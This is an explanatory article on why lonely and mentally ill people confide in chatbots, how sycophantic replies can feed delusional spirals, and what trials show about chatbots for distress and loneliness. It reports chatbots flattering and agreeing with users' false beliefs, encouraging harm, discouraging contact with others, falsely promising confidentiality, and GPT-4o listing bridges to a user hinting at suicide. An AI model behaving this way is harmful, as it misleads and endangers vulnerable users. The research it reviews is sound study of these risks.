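# Chatbots as Confidants: Why Isolated and Mentally Ill People Turn to Them, and How Comfort Can Become a Shared Delusion

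## Chatbots, delusions and the idea of a shared delusion

Chatbots are computer programs that converse in text or speech. Those discussed here run on large language models, which developers train on enormous amounts of writing. Some are general-purpose, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, while others, such as Replika, are sold as companions. Many people use them as confidants and tell them about a bereavement, a failing marriage or a fear they would not mention to a doctor. After weeks of such conversation, a small number have come to believe that they had invented a revolutionary mathematical formula, that the chatbot was conscious and loved them, or that the FBI was after them.

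*An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a loop to explain how chatbots that people use for comfort can help them lose touch with reality. Turn by turn, the user's messages shape the chatbot's replies, and the replies shape what the user believes. If the replies mostly agree with the user, they can endorse and enlarge a passing suspicion. A conversation in which the chatbot helps the user grow more confident in a false belief is a delusional spiral. Psychiatrists have described a similar process between people since the nineteenth century, in which two people living close together can come to hold the same delusion.

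### How a chatbot produces a reply

A language model writes a reply by computing which word, or piece of a word, is likely to follow the text so far, adding a likely candidate, and repeating until the reply is complete. The likelihoods reflect statistical patterns in the training text, and developers then adjust them with further training that favours replies human raters prefer. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, warn that the output can therefore seem empathic or authoritative without real comprehension or verified facts behind it.

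A model's context window is the text it takes into account when it writes its next reply. It holds the developer's standing instructions, the user's messages, the chatbot's earlier replies and any files or web pages added to the conversation. When a conversation grows too long for the window, the software drops or condenses the oldest parts. Many products also keep a stored memory, a set of notes from earlier conversations that the software copies into the context window of a new one. When a user returns after a week and the chatbot asks about her sister's operation, she may feel remembered, but the chatbot is drawing on a note that the software copied into the window.

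A chatbot's information about someone's life comes from what that person typed, said, uploaded or gave it access to. If a user believes that a neighbour moved the bins as a signal, even a chatbot that can search the web can't check whether this is true. A friend who hears the same story may know the neighbour, and may also notice that the person telling it has not slept.

In *Chatbots and delusions*, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard (2025) describes opening a new ChatGPT account and pretending to be at least hypomanic, meaning abnormally elated and driven. The replies praised his energy, drafted a flirtatious message to a waitress, and supplied a pitch for "AETHERIUM", a cryptocurrency whose value would follow the planets. ChatGPT produced a sensible list of the exchange's risks, beginning with the reinforcement of manic or grandiose thinking, only after he dropped the act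 and asked whether it could identify the problem. Østergaard concedes that this was a single conversation and that he may have led the chatbot on. Still, the context window contained nothing that could distinguish his act from real elation.

### Delusion, psychosis and reality testing

Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality. It can include delusions, hallucinations (perceptions with no outside source, such as voices) and disordered thought. Engineers also use "hallucination" for a chatbot's false statements, which causes some confusion. Tong, Gong and Yao (2026) keep the two meanings apart in *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*. A chatbot's false statement can contribute to a delusion without the user hearing or seeing anything that is not there.

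The American diagnostic manual, DSM-5-TR, defines delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". The World Health Organization's classification, ICD-11, has a similar definition and adds that the belief must not be normal in the person's culture. Under both definitions, a belief can be false without being a delusion. Someone who wrongly thinks that the pharmacy closes at six will give up the belief on finding it open at seven, while a person with a delusion about the pharmacy will keep the belief and explain the open door some other way, such as by deciding that the staff knew he was coming.

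In such a case, the person's reality testing fails. Reality testing means checking one's beliefs and perceptions against the world and against what other people say, and much of it happens unintentionally. A man mentions an odd idea at dinner, his wife frowns, and he becomes a little less sure of it. Tong and colleagues cite work by the psychologist Philippa Garety and her co-authors, who argue that isolation helps maintain psychotic interpretations by cutting people off from more ordinary explanations of the same events.

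An overvalued idea falls between a plain mistake and a delusion. The German psychiatrist Carl Wernicke introduced the term in 1892 for a belief that grows out of normal thinking, carries great emotional weight and comes to dominate a person's life. Dork, Dimenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Overvalued Ideas*, list anorexia among the disorders in which later writers have found such ideas. Karl Jaspers, the psychiatrist and philosopher, held that an overvalued idea is understandable given the person's experiences, wishes and moods, whereas a true delusion is not. Kristinsdottir, Freestone and colleagues (2025), in *Pathological fixation on shared beliefs*, add some practical signs: overvalued ideas develop gradually, and the people who hold them usually care a good deal whether others agree, while delusions tend to begin suddenly and leave the person indifferent to other opinions.

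Experts have not settled the boundary between overvalued ideas and delusions. Wernicke thought of overvalued ideas as beliefs that a group shares, while DSM-5 reserves the term for beliefs that the person's culture or subculture does not accept. This uncertainty matters for chatbots because most reported cases start with everyday use and drift slowly. By Kristinsdottir and colleagues' signs, that looks more like an overvalued idea than a delusion, at least early on. *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) similarly suggests that the vulnerability of people with no previous illness may have more to do with confirmation bias, overvalued ideas or openness to social influence than with the disturbed thinking of schizophrenia. Tong and colleagues say that the published cases probably mix overvalued ideas with other conditions, and that existing reports are not enough to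 tell them apart reliably. Newspaper accounts seldom record how the person responded to contrary evidence, which a diagnosis would depend on.

### Folie à deux

The French psychiatrists Charles Lasègue and Jules Falret coined the term *folie à deux*, "madness for two", in 1877. They were not the first to notice the condition. Jules Baillarger had described it in 1860 as *folie communiquée*, according to the case report *A typical shared psychotic disorder*. But their account set the pattern for later definitions. Another case report, *Folie a Deux*, gives their three conditions:

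- A more active and intelligent person imposes the delusion on a more passive one.
- The two live closely together, without outside influence.
- The delusion has some plausibility and draws on common experience, hopes and fears.

Later writers call the first person the primary, or inducer, and the second person the secondary. In the classic description, the secondary was mentally healthy beforehand and recovers quickly once the two live apart, so separation became the standard treatment.

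The second condition bears most directly on lonely people and chatbots, and there is some evidence for it. *The nosological significance of Folie à Deux* (Arnone, Patel and Tan, 2006) reviewed 42 cases published between 1993 and 2005. All but one involved members of the same close family, including couples, and the case reports mentioned social isolation in 27 of the 42 (64%). An earlier review of cases from 1942 to 1993 found isolation in 84%. These figures may not be representative, because they come from cases that a doctor thought worth publishing. The textbook description also includes isolation, so doctors may have looked for it and recognised the syndrome more readily when they found it. Neither review compared the pairs with equally isolated pairs who stayed well.

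Later cases fit other parts of the 1877 description less well. Of the 42 secondaries, 12 had another psychiatric diagnosis, which was schizophrenia in six cases, and the proportion with another diagnosis was far higher in the earlier review. Doctors relied on separation alone for only eight of the 42. Arnone and colleagues conclude that contact with the primary may sometimes affect only the timing of an illness that the secondary would have developed anyway. In every case where a chatbot takes the place of the primary, it is likewise uncertain whether the contact caused the illness or only affected its timing.

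DSM-IV listed the condition as "shared psychotic disorder" and ICD-10 as "induced delusional disorder". DSM-5 abolished the separate diagnosis. According to the case report *Folie À Trois*, the manual now lists delusional symptoms in the partner of someone with delusional disorder under a residual category for psychotic disorders that fit nowhere else. ICD-11 keeps the older name only as an entry under delusional disorder, as the French medical terminology catalogue CISMeF records. Several researchers have nonetheless revived the phrase folie à deux for chatbots, adding "digital" or "technological", though a program does not fit easily into either partner's role.

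### The label "AI psychosis"

In August 2023, nine months after the release of ChatGPT, Østergaard warned in an editorial for the journal *Schizophrenia Bulletin* that chatbots might trigger or worsen delusions in people prone to psychosis. His two main reasons were that chatting with them feels like talking to a real person, and that the technology is obscure enough to leave plenty of room for paranoid explanations. He had no cases at the time, and later described the concern at that point as "merely based on speculation".

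The press began reporting many cases in the spring and summer of 2025, and the terms "ChatGPT psychosis" and "AI psychosis" spread with them. In August, *ChatGPT psychosis* (Dolan, 2025), an article on the science news site PsyPost, reported that Østergaard's prediction seemed to be coming true. Østergaard's follow-up, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbots and Delusions* (2025), has the subtitle "From Guesswork to Emerging Cases". At about the same time, the psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin and his group at King's College London collected 17 cases from media reports. Morrin told Scientific American, in *Truth, Romance and the Divine*, that the cases showed clear signs of delusional belief but none of the hallucinations or disordered thought that would suggest a longer-term disorder such as schizophrenia.

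That finding is the main objection to the label. "Psychosis" covers a range of symptoms, and the reported cases mostly show one of them. Au Yeung and colleagues compared the published accounts with the symptom lists in DSM-5-TR and ICD-11 and reached a similar conclusion. Hallucinations are rare in the accounts, and when they occur, the user has often gone without sleep. Classic thought disorder is not prominent either, although some users write at great length with the chatbot and adopt its loose associations. People withdraw from friends and family but socialize intensely with the chatbot, which differs from the reduced social interest seen in schizophrenia.

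The label also suggests a cause that nobody has established, and Au Yeung and colleagues add that it can stigmatise. In popular use it now covers mania without psychotic symptoms, and emotional dependence that might better be compared to an addiction. For these reasons many researchers prefer "AI-associated delusions", which names the usual symptom and claims only a link. Usage still varies. Au Yeung and colleagues write "AI-associated psychosis", while Tong and colleagues choose "AI-induced psychosis" and explain that they do not mean "induced" causally, although the word normally implies a cause. Hudon and Stip (2025), in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or "AI Psychosis"*, keep the popular term as a descriptive label and say they are not proposing a new syndrome. None of these writers treats their chosen term as a recognised diagnosis.

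The preferred term, AI-associated delusions, is also hard to apply because Augustin and colleagues include their proposed explanation, co-construction, in its definition. They define these delusions as persistent false beliefs that a user and a chatbot actively build and elaborate together over sustained use. A patient with a delusion and a heavy chatbot habit therefore meets the definition only if someone can show that the conversations helped create the belief.

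### Machines in older delusions

Delusions have featured new technology for at least two centuries. In 1810 the London apothecary John Haslam published an account of James Tilly Matthews, who believed that an "air loom" was controlling him with magnetically charged gases. The Austrian psychoanalyst Victor Tausk named the pattern in 1919 when he described patients who attributed their thoughts, movements and bodily sensations to an "influencing machine". Bokhari, Osman and colleagues (2026) trace the history of these delusions up to the present in *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age*. Slovenian psychiatric records from 1881 to 2000 show a significant rise in delusions of influence and control after radio and television arrived. At one American outpatient programme, 104 of the 201 patients with delusions between 2016 and 2024 described delusions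 involving technology, and the odds of such delusions rose by about 15% with each later year of admission. In other studies, some patients who had never used the internet had delusions about it.

On this evidence, technology supplies the content of a delusion, while the underlying themes of persecution, control and special importance change little. Morrin argues that chatbots differ from earlier technologies because they take part, though a sceptic can reasonably see them as only the latest machine on the list. People can form paranoid ideas about a radio or a satellite, but a chatbot also replies when accused of spying, immediately and in terms that fit the accusation. As a working hypothesis, Augustin and colleagues describe a possible change from delusions about technology to delusions that people build through conversation with it. They leave open whether the mechanism is new or an old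 one intensified.

One undisputed difference is that Matthews's own mind supplied whatever he heard from the operators of the air loom, while a chatbot's replies come from outside the user. Those replies are also often preserved in a transcript that a relative or doctor can read.

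## Why isolated or ill people confide in chatbots

Most people who use chatbots use them to look things up. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026, and *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49% used chatbots. Pew's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* reports that 42% of adults use them to search for information, 10% for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship. Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* shows that use for emotional support falls sharply with age, from 20% of adults under 30 to 13% of those aged 30 to 49, 4% of those aged 50 to 64, and 2% of those 65 and older. Women are slightly more likely than men to seek emotional support from a chatbot, but no more likely to seek companionship.

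### Why the estimates differ

*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) gives other estimates of emotional and social use, ranging from 2% to 24%. Much of this variation comes from counting different things. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (Bernaerts, Buelens and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that match both ends of the range. One found that 1.9% of about a million ChatGPT conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. The other, an American survey, found that 24% of adults had used a language model for mental health support. The first figure is a share of conversations and the second is a share of people. If a woman has forty-nine conversations with ChatGPT about spreadsheets and one about her divorce, a survey counts her as an emotional user, though only one in fifty of her conversations is emotional.

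The estimate also depends on which conversations are counted. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) cites an estimate by Anthropic, which makes Claude, that 2.9% of conversations with Claude were "affective", meaning they involved things like emotional support, advice or companionship. Anthropic later found that roughly 6% of conversations from March and April 2026 involved "personal guidance". But according to Bernaerts and colleagues, over a quarter of those guidance conversations were about health and wellness, and only 12.3% were about relationships.

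Estimates also depend on whether they count all adults or only chatbot users. Pew's 10% is a share of all adults, about half of whom never use a chatbot, so it comes to roughly 20% of chatbot users. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) cites another nationally representative American survey, in which about 25% of users had turned to AI for emotional support. *Generative AI as a de facto mental health provider* (Refoua, Gigi and colleagues, 2026) reports 29.3% in its own study of 584 users. As shares of users, the three figures are fairly close. The time period matters too. About 8% of British adults use AI for emotional purposes in a given week, while a poll for a charity found that 37% had turned to a chatbot for mental health support at some point.

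Some of the highest figures come from surveys with the broadest wording. Open Minds' *More Than Half Of Survey Respondents Use AI To Help Manage Stress* reports on a December 2025 survey of 507 American adults for George Mason University, in which 53.6% used chatbots to help manage stress, anxiety or other mental health needs. That is five times the figure Pew found two months later, though both surveys were meant to be nationally representative. Someone who asked a chatbot for a breathing exercise before an exam would count under the university's wording but perhaps not under Pew's. But the wording is unlikely to explain the whole gap, and Pew's figure is probably more reliable because its survey had ten times as many respondents.

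Surveys that rely on a single question can overcount people who use AI for emotional support, because some respondents misunderstand the question. In April 2024, Luo, Wang and colleagues screened 4,387 people on a recruitment website for *Seeking Emotional and Mental Health Support From Generative AI* (2025), and about 10% said they used AI for emotional and mental health needs. Of the 334 people in this group who completed a longer questionnaire, 64 failed a validity check, mostly because they had misunderstood what emotional and mental health support meant.

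Many people who try AI companions don't use them regularly. In *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), 20.2% of respondents had used an AI companion at least once. Nearly a third of those had tried one only once or twice, while 44% used one at least weekly, or about 9% of the whole sample. The pattern is similar among American teenagers. *AI Is Turning Too Human* (2026) cites surveys in which 72% had used an AI companion at least once, but only 16% used chatbots for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice.

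The rates are higher among people who are ill or in distress. In Refoua and colleagues' study, 47.0% of users with severe psychological distress sought emotional support or coping advice from AI. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports almost the same proportions from a paper by Dorit Hadar Shoval, one of Refoua's co-authors, so this is probably the same study. Bernaerts and colleagues cite two independent surveys of adults with a past or present mental health condition. In the American survey, 49% of 499 people had used a language model for mental health support. In the Dutch one, 38% of 771 had talked to generative AI about psychological complaints. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (2026) cites a British survey in which 35% of children aged 9 to 17 said that chatting with an AI felt like talking to a friend. The figure was 50% among children with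 special educational needs or a condition that required professional help.

Ill people have more to seek help with, so their higher rates of chatbot use are not surprising. These rates don't explain why they turn to a chatbot in particular, when a friend, a doctor or a telephone helpline might also help.

### Always available

The simplest reason is that a chatbot is always available. Bernaerts and colleagues surveyed 349 Belgians who had used chatbots for mental health support, and constant availability was the most common answer in both samples, chosen by 70.3% of 276 members of the public and 63% of 73 psychology students. They recruited the public sample through LinkedIn, press articles and lectures, so it probably overrepresents people interested in the subject.

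Availability matters most at night. For *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) collected written accounts from 53 American adults who had used AI during a mental health crisis, described to them as an overwhelming emotional state that disrupts normal functioning. 32% said they had no access to a professional or a peer at the time. Some had a regular therapist who was not working at that hour. Ajmani and colleagues cite research showing that suicide attempts peak between midnight and three in the morning. One respondent described the chatbot as a bridge until they could call their therapist in the morning.

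Helplines are also open at night, but these respondents rarely used them. Over half had never tried one, and none reported contacting one after the AI conversation they described, even when the chatbot repeatedly recommended it. One person wrote that turning to ChatGPT "took the least amount of effort". A helpline caller has to speak aloud, perhaps with family asleep in the next room, and explain everything to a stranger, while a chatbot user only has to type and can stop at any moment without being rude.

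The cost of professional care and the wait for it add to chatbots' appeal. Ajmani and colleagues note that half of American adults who need mental health services never receive treatment. Refoua and colleagues report that British users often turn to chatbots to bridge long waits, and that Kenya has about 100 psychiatrists for 50 million people. They also cite a survey in which the most common reasons for using AI were accessibility (90.1%), low or no cost (70.4%) and reduced stigma (46.5%). In Belgium, a third of the public sample mentioned that chatbots were free or cheaper than professional help, and 80.1% used a free version.

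*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* argues that people often start getting emotional support from chatbots by accident, while using a general-purpose one for ordinary tasks. A student asking for help with an email to her supervisor, for example, might mention that she is dreading the reply and get a sympathetic paragraph along with the draft. This fits the Belgian survey, in which 38.4% of the public sample said they used chatbots for everything, and so for mental health as well.

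Ajmani and colleagues take nearly the opposite view, that turning to AI was "not passive or accidental" for their respondents, who had deliberately looked for help. The two accounts probably describe different moments. Ajmani and colleagues asked about one memorable crisis, and by then a person may well have learned from many smaller exchanges that the chatbot would answer kindly. This is a guess, because their survey did not ask how the habit began.

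### Judgement and the fear of being a burden

Many of these users already receive care, so a lack of it can't be the whole explanation. In the Belgian public sample, 42.2% were in psychological treatment and another 39.9% had been in the past. In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026) asked why people with serious mental health problems still choose a chatbot.

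They gathered more than 3.3 million posts, written between January 2023 and January 2026, from Reddit, a discussion site where people usually write under pseudonyms. The posts came from 33 communities, including ones for depression, schizophrenia and AI relationships. A program scored each post by how closely its sentences resembled examples of AI use and examples of severe distress or suicide risk, and filtering by these scores left 2,008 posts. The researchers based their final analysis on 230 of these and sorted what people described into 27 themes, covering what led up to the conversation, what the chatbot did and how the person felt afterwards. When three of the researchers independently labelled the same 100 posts, they agreed only moderately. They therefore use the themes to organise the accounts and draw no conclusions about how common each theme is.

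To see whether the themes held more widely, the researchers used them to design a survey of 202 American adults. All had used a chatbot for emotional support in the past year and had also experienced at least one of the following: suicidal thoughts, self-harm, emergency or inpatient care, or symptoms of or treatment for a diagnosed condition. The group was severely affected. In that year, 51.5% had some form of suicidal thoughts, and 43.1% scored in the range for serious distress over the past month. Most also had access to care, with 71.3% in therapy, on psychiatric medication, or both.

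The most common reason for turning to AI was not wanting to burden or worry another person, which 62.4% of respondents selected. The second, at 53.0%, was worry about being judged or misunderstood if they talked to someone. Fewer said they could not afford professional support (30.7%) or could not get it soon enough (29.2%). When asked for their most important reason, 49.0% gave one that concerned other people, while 18.8% named a barrier in the care system.

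That last comparison is weaker than it looks because, as Varadarajan and colleagues acknowledge, the list offered more interpersonal reasons than practical ones, which gave the interpersonal group more chances to collect a first choice. The figures for individual reasons don't have this problem, and the figure for burden is still twice the figure for cost. However, most people in the sample were receiving treatment, so it would include fewer people who can't get it, and the result is weak evidence about those with no care at all.

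Fear of being a burden was a reason for confiding in chatbots for 62.4% of participants, while only 40.1% said they had no one they trusted to talk to. Some had people around them but kept quiet to avoid burdening them. One participant, already in therapy, used AI to get through panic attacks for this reason. Another expected people to want something useful in return for emotional support.

Perceived burdensomeness is psychologists' term for the belief that one's troubles, or one's existence, weigh on others. In the interpersonal theory of suicide, it and a sense of not belonging are the two feelings that contribute to the wish to die. Varadarajan and colleagues note that they asked only about not wanting to burden someone with a particular problem, which is much milder. They also cite experiments in which people underestimated how willing others were to help and overestimated how inconvenient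 helping would be. Those experiments did not involve mental health crises. If people make the same mistake in a crisis, someone who always turns to a chatbot never finds out that a relative would have been glad to help.

In the survey, 21.3% of participants were afraid of what might happen if they told a professional. One worried that being hospitalised would leave nobody to watch their husband, who had Alzheimer's disease. Varadarajan and colleagues link such answers to earlier research on people who avoid care because they fear involuntary hospitalisation or an encounter with the police. These fears may strongly affect somebody who has begun to suspect a conspiracy, since telling a doctor could lead to either. A further 27.7% of participants worried that their problem was not serious enough for professional help.

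Ajmani and colleagues found the same fears in a different order. Of their 53 respondents, 33% had feared judgement and 26% had not wanted to burden anyone. One was not out as gay or transgender to family and friends and lived in an area they called homophobic. Another wanted to talk to "something that doesn't have to hold a burden". In 40% of the accounts, the crisis had started with loss or conflict in a relationship, such as a death, an infidelity or a family fight, and the person who would normally have listened was sometimes the cause. One respondent was having trouble with a boyfriend who was their only support.

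Availability ranked first in one survey and being a burden ranked first in another, while judgement and lack of access were nearly level in the third. Much of this difference comes from the answers people could choose from. Bernaerts and colleagues listed constant availability but not being a burden, and only six people wrote in that they didn't want to bother anyone. Varadarajan and colleagues listed being a burden, but their practical options were about professional care being too expensive or too slow. Ajmani and colleagues avoided this problem by letting people write freely and sorting the answers afterwards, but their 53 volunteers, recruited through a mental health charity's website and newsletter, are too few to settle the order. The reasons can also overlap. Someone who wants to talk at three in the morning may have no friend who is awake, and may feel like a burden if they wake one.

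### What these users wanted from the replies

Among Varadarajan and colleagues' participants, 74.8% often or very often found their conversations with AI helpful or relieving, while 3.0% found them harmful or destabilising that often. People with and without recent suicidal thoughts reported similar benefits.

The harms were less evenly spread, and the most vulnerable participants reported them most often. In the survey, 54.0% of participants said a chatbot had at least once encouraged or normalised something harmful, discouraged them from talking to others, or reinforced an ungrounded belief. The share was 44.1% among those without active suicidal thoughts, 66.7% among those with them, and 90.5% among the 21 people who had spent time in a psychiatric hospital that year. How often someone used AI made no detectable difference. These are people's own recollections, and the survey could not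 establish whether bad replies made them worse or whether people who were already worse received, or noticed, more bad replies.

Survey participants rated the importance of seven chatbot qualities on a scale from 1 to 5. Honesty about uncertainty and limitations came first, with an average of 4.46, followed by openness about privacy, practical guidance and respectful pushback. Emotional warmth came last, but its average of 3.99 was only about half a point lower than the highest, so participants wanted warmth too. Sycophancy, a chatbot's habit of agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy, had affected 73.8% of them. Participants rejected it more strongly than any other behaviour in the survey, and it had the strongest correlation with bad outcomes. However, people who ask for pushback in a questionnaire may enjoy it less when they receive it.

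Participants ranked six possible chatbot replies to someone who reveals suicidal thoughts. Their favourite was to acknowledge the user and then show standard crisis resources. They were split on immediately connecting the user to a human, which 21.8% ranked first and 24.8% ranked last.

The researchers then compared participants by how severe and pressing their condition was. For each participant, they took the average rank of the three replies that continued the conversation and subtracted the average rank of the three that escalated by offering resources or a handover. The result can run from −3 to +3, and a positive score means that the person preferred escalation. It averaged +1.30 among participants with no suicidal thoughts in the past year, +0.54 among those with any, and +0.07 among those with two or more signs of high risk. The last group was close to indifferent on average, although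 clinical guidelines would most favour escalation for these people.

This makes sense if they had chosen a chatbot for fear of alarming someone, since an automatic handover would bring that fear back. In the survey, participants who recalled a chatbot suggesting that they contact a friend, relative or peer had about twice the odds of reporting that they had contacted someone they trusted. Suggestions to seek professional or crisis help, which 89.1% had received, had no detectable association with contacting a professional. Neither finding shows cause and effect. For example, people with a supportive friend may mention that friend and so prompt the suggestion.

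### Do people tell a machine more?

Experiments can show whether people reveal more because they feel less judged, which surveys cannot. The classic experiments predate chatbots like ChatGPT. In 2014, Gale Lucas and colleagues at the University of Southern California had people answer personal questions from an animated interviewer. They told some participants that a computer was running the interviewer and others that a person was operating it. Those who thought they were talking to a computer reported less fear of disclosing personal information and tried less hard to make a good impression. Observers also rated them as more willing to disclose, apparently because they believed nobody was listening.

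In 2018 Annabell Ho, Jeff Hancock and Adam Miner tested whether such disclosure helps. All their participants typed to a human, but some believed they were typing to a chatbot. Talking about feelings helped to a similar degree under either belief. Together, the two experiments suggest that believing the listener is a machine can make it easier to start talking without reducing the relief people get from it. Both involved a single laboratory session, however, and people who return every night for months may behave differently.

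Evidence about current chatbots comes mostly from what users say. Refoua and colleagues, citing earlier work, state that feeling unjudged encourages people to disclose more deeply to chatbots than to human listeners. In the Belgian survey, 46.6% of students and 38% of the public found it easier to talk to a chatbot than to a real person, and one participant called the experience "liberating and safe because they never judge". The 270 regular users whom Luo and colleagues questioned in the spring of 2024 mentioned free expression among the reasons ChatGPT helped them, though some also felt embarrassed about it.

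The advantage should be greatest for people with social anxiety, who dread other people's scrutiny. Dohnány and colleagues argue that a chatbot spares them the risk of rejection and the work of negotiating another person's needs. But social anxiety persists partly because people avoid the situations that would prove their fears exaggerated, and Dohnány and colleagues worry that a comfortable alternative makes avoidance easier. Each conversation that moves from a person to a chatbot is also a lost opportunity for reality testing. The argument is plausible but has little direct evidence so far. Varadarajan and colleagues cite a study in which people with different levels of social anxiety placed different weight on non-judgemental replies, trust and reliability, which at least suggests that they come to chatbots with different needs. Refoua and colleagues say that people with insecure attachment,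 who tend to expect rejection or keep others at a distance, are among the most inclined to rely on AI for support.

### How accurate the perception is

Perceived non-judgement is the user's sense that a chatbot will not think less of them. This is partly accurate because, as far as anyone knows, a chatbot doesn't form a low opinion of someone after a conversation or share one with people they know. But its replies can contain prejudices from its training text. Dohnány and colleagues list stigma about psychiatric illness among the biases that models can absorb this way.

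In a study published in 2025, Jared Moore and colleagues tested whether language models are neutral about people with mental illness. They gave the models short descriptions of people with different conditions, then asked the kind of questions researchers use to measure public stigma, such as whether one would be willing to work closely with the person described. The answers showed more stigma towards schizophrenia and alcohol dependence than towards depression. People prone to psychosis would therefore have more reason than most to doubt that a chatbot is neutral about them.

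People with a mental illness may never notice a chatbot's prejudice against their condition. Moore and colleagues asked about a third person, but the same model could give a prejudiced answer about "someone with schizophrenia" and only sympathy to a user with schizophrenia who describes his own day. A reply without judgement can also be a poor one. Ajmani and colleagues describe another test from the study, in which a message mentioned a lost job and then asked about tall bridges in New York. GPT-4o replied with a list of bridges. Newer models may do better on both tests.

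The sense of privacy is less well founded. About a quarter of the Belgian public sample and a third of the students gave anonymity as a reason for using chatbots. But Refoua and colleagues warn that companies may store conversations, analyse them and use them to train models, and that users often can't tell who has access. They advise people to assume that nothing they type is confidential. An employee may later read what someone told a chatbot in the belief that no human was listening. Some of Varadarajan and colleagues' participants said a chatbot had promised them confidentiality, and these participants also tended to rely on AI more.

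About seven in ten Americans expect AI to make their personal information less secure, and only 3% expect it to make it more secure, according to Gottfried and colleagues. Perhaps many users still confide in chatbots because they worry less about what a company knows than about disappointing a mother or a colleague they will see tomorrow.

People may also hide that they confide in a chatbot. One of Ajmani and colleagues' respondents found it too embarrassing to admit to using AI for a "traumatized brain". In Belgium, 64% of the public sample who were in treatment had not told their therapist about their chatbot conversations, and neither had 83.3% of students with current or past treatment. Perhaps some had never thought to mention them, but a therapist who doesn't know about the conversations can't ask what the chatbot has been saying.

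## What regular comfort from a chatbot does over weeks

Most people who confide in chatbots say it helps. Controlled trials can test whether they improve more than they would have anyway. The results depend on the kind of chatbot, what the researchers compare it with, and how long they wait before measuring.

### Chatbots for distress

*Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) pooled 14 randomised trials of generative chatbots with 6,314 participants. The comparison groups received other help, such as reading material or routine care, or nothing. On average, people given a chatbot ended with less depression, anxiety or other distress than the comparison groups, by 0.30 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's scores vary). With a difference of that size, a randomly chosen chatbot user would be doing better than a randomly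 chosen member of the comparison group about 58% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect.

This average is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.004, almost no effect, to 0.59. The likely range for the true effect in a new setting is wider still, from −0.85, a serious harm, to 1.67, a very large benefit. The trials had little in common, which may explain some of the spread. One compared a chatbot with a nurse hotline for school parents in Hong Kong. Another gave a chatbot to students on an English course in China, and a third used ChatGPT to answer questions from older patients deciding whether to consent to knee surgery. Chatbots that mainly offered company or emotional support did better than those built around a task, but other differences between the trials may explain this.

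*The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* summarises an older meta-analysis of 18 trials with 3,477 participants. Most of the trials lasted four to eight weeks, and the analysis found similar effects of 0.26 for depression and 0.19 for anxiety. A modest short-term benefit therefore seems likely, at least for people who take part in such trials.

In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues tested Dartmouth College's Therabot, a generative chatbot built for treatment, in a trial of 210 adults recruited through advertisements on Meta's platforms. All had major depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers gave Therabot to 106 and put the rest on a waiting list. According to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), symptoms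 fell by an average of 51% among users with depression. That figure compares people with their own earlier scores, and some would have recovered without treatment. The comparison with the waiting list is better evidence and also favoured Therabot, but people on a waiting list know they are not being treated, which can make almost any treatment look good.

These results don't carry over to ordinary chatbots. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) quotes the Therabot researchers as writing that companion chatbots can be highly engaging but that nobody has trained or evaluated them to treat clinical-level symptoms.

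We also learn little from these results about the people at greatest risk. None of the three groups in the Therabot trial was for people with psychosis or mania, and researchers often exclude people in an acute crisis from such trials for their safety. *Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety* (Satake, Costello and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 17 studies of older people but left out those with cognitive impairment. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* (Wang, RW and colleagues, 2026) examined 286 studies of health chatbots, only 30 of them about mental health, and found that the studies concentrated on less severe conditions and that few followed people over time.

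### Chatbots for loneliness

Companion chatbots reliably make people feel less lonely for a while. In a week-long experiment in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), participants' loneliness scores fell by about 7.6 points, from an average of 36.6, after they talked to a chatbot. They had underestimated how much it would help. But loneliness also fell gradually over the week in the control group without a chatbot. The paper suggests that the daily check-ins may themselves have felt caring.

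*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review of research on attachment to chatbots, describes other encouraging results. In one experiment, an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube, keeping a journal or talking to a task-based assistant, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. In another study, students who used a wellness companion app for six weeks improved in emotional and general well-being compared with students without it.

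*A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, 2025) reports a longer comparison with human company, which had a different result. Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues at the University of British Columbia recruited 296 students in their first semester, when many have left their old friends and not yet made new ones. They randomly assigned each student to do one of three things daily for two weeks: text another first-year student from the study, text a chatbot called Sam, or write a single sentence about their day. Sam's instructions, based on research into relationships, called for attentive and supportive replies.

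The students who texted each other became about 9% less lonely, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Those who texted the chatbot Sam ended up no less lonely than those who wrote one sentence a day. Petrova (2026) adds in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* that Sam lifted students' moods immediately after a conversation, but these lifts did not add up to a lasting improvement.

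The researchers' analysis of the messages found that Sam's replies showed more empathy than the students' did, so a lack of empathy can't explain this. The researchers suspect that people also need to give support, and participants showed much less empathy towards Sam than towards a fellow student. A fellow student can also invite someone to a study group, and a third of the students who texted each other swapped contact details at the end.

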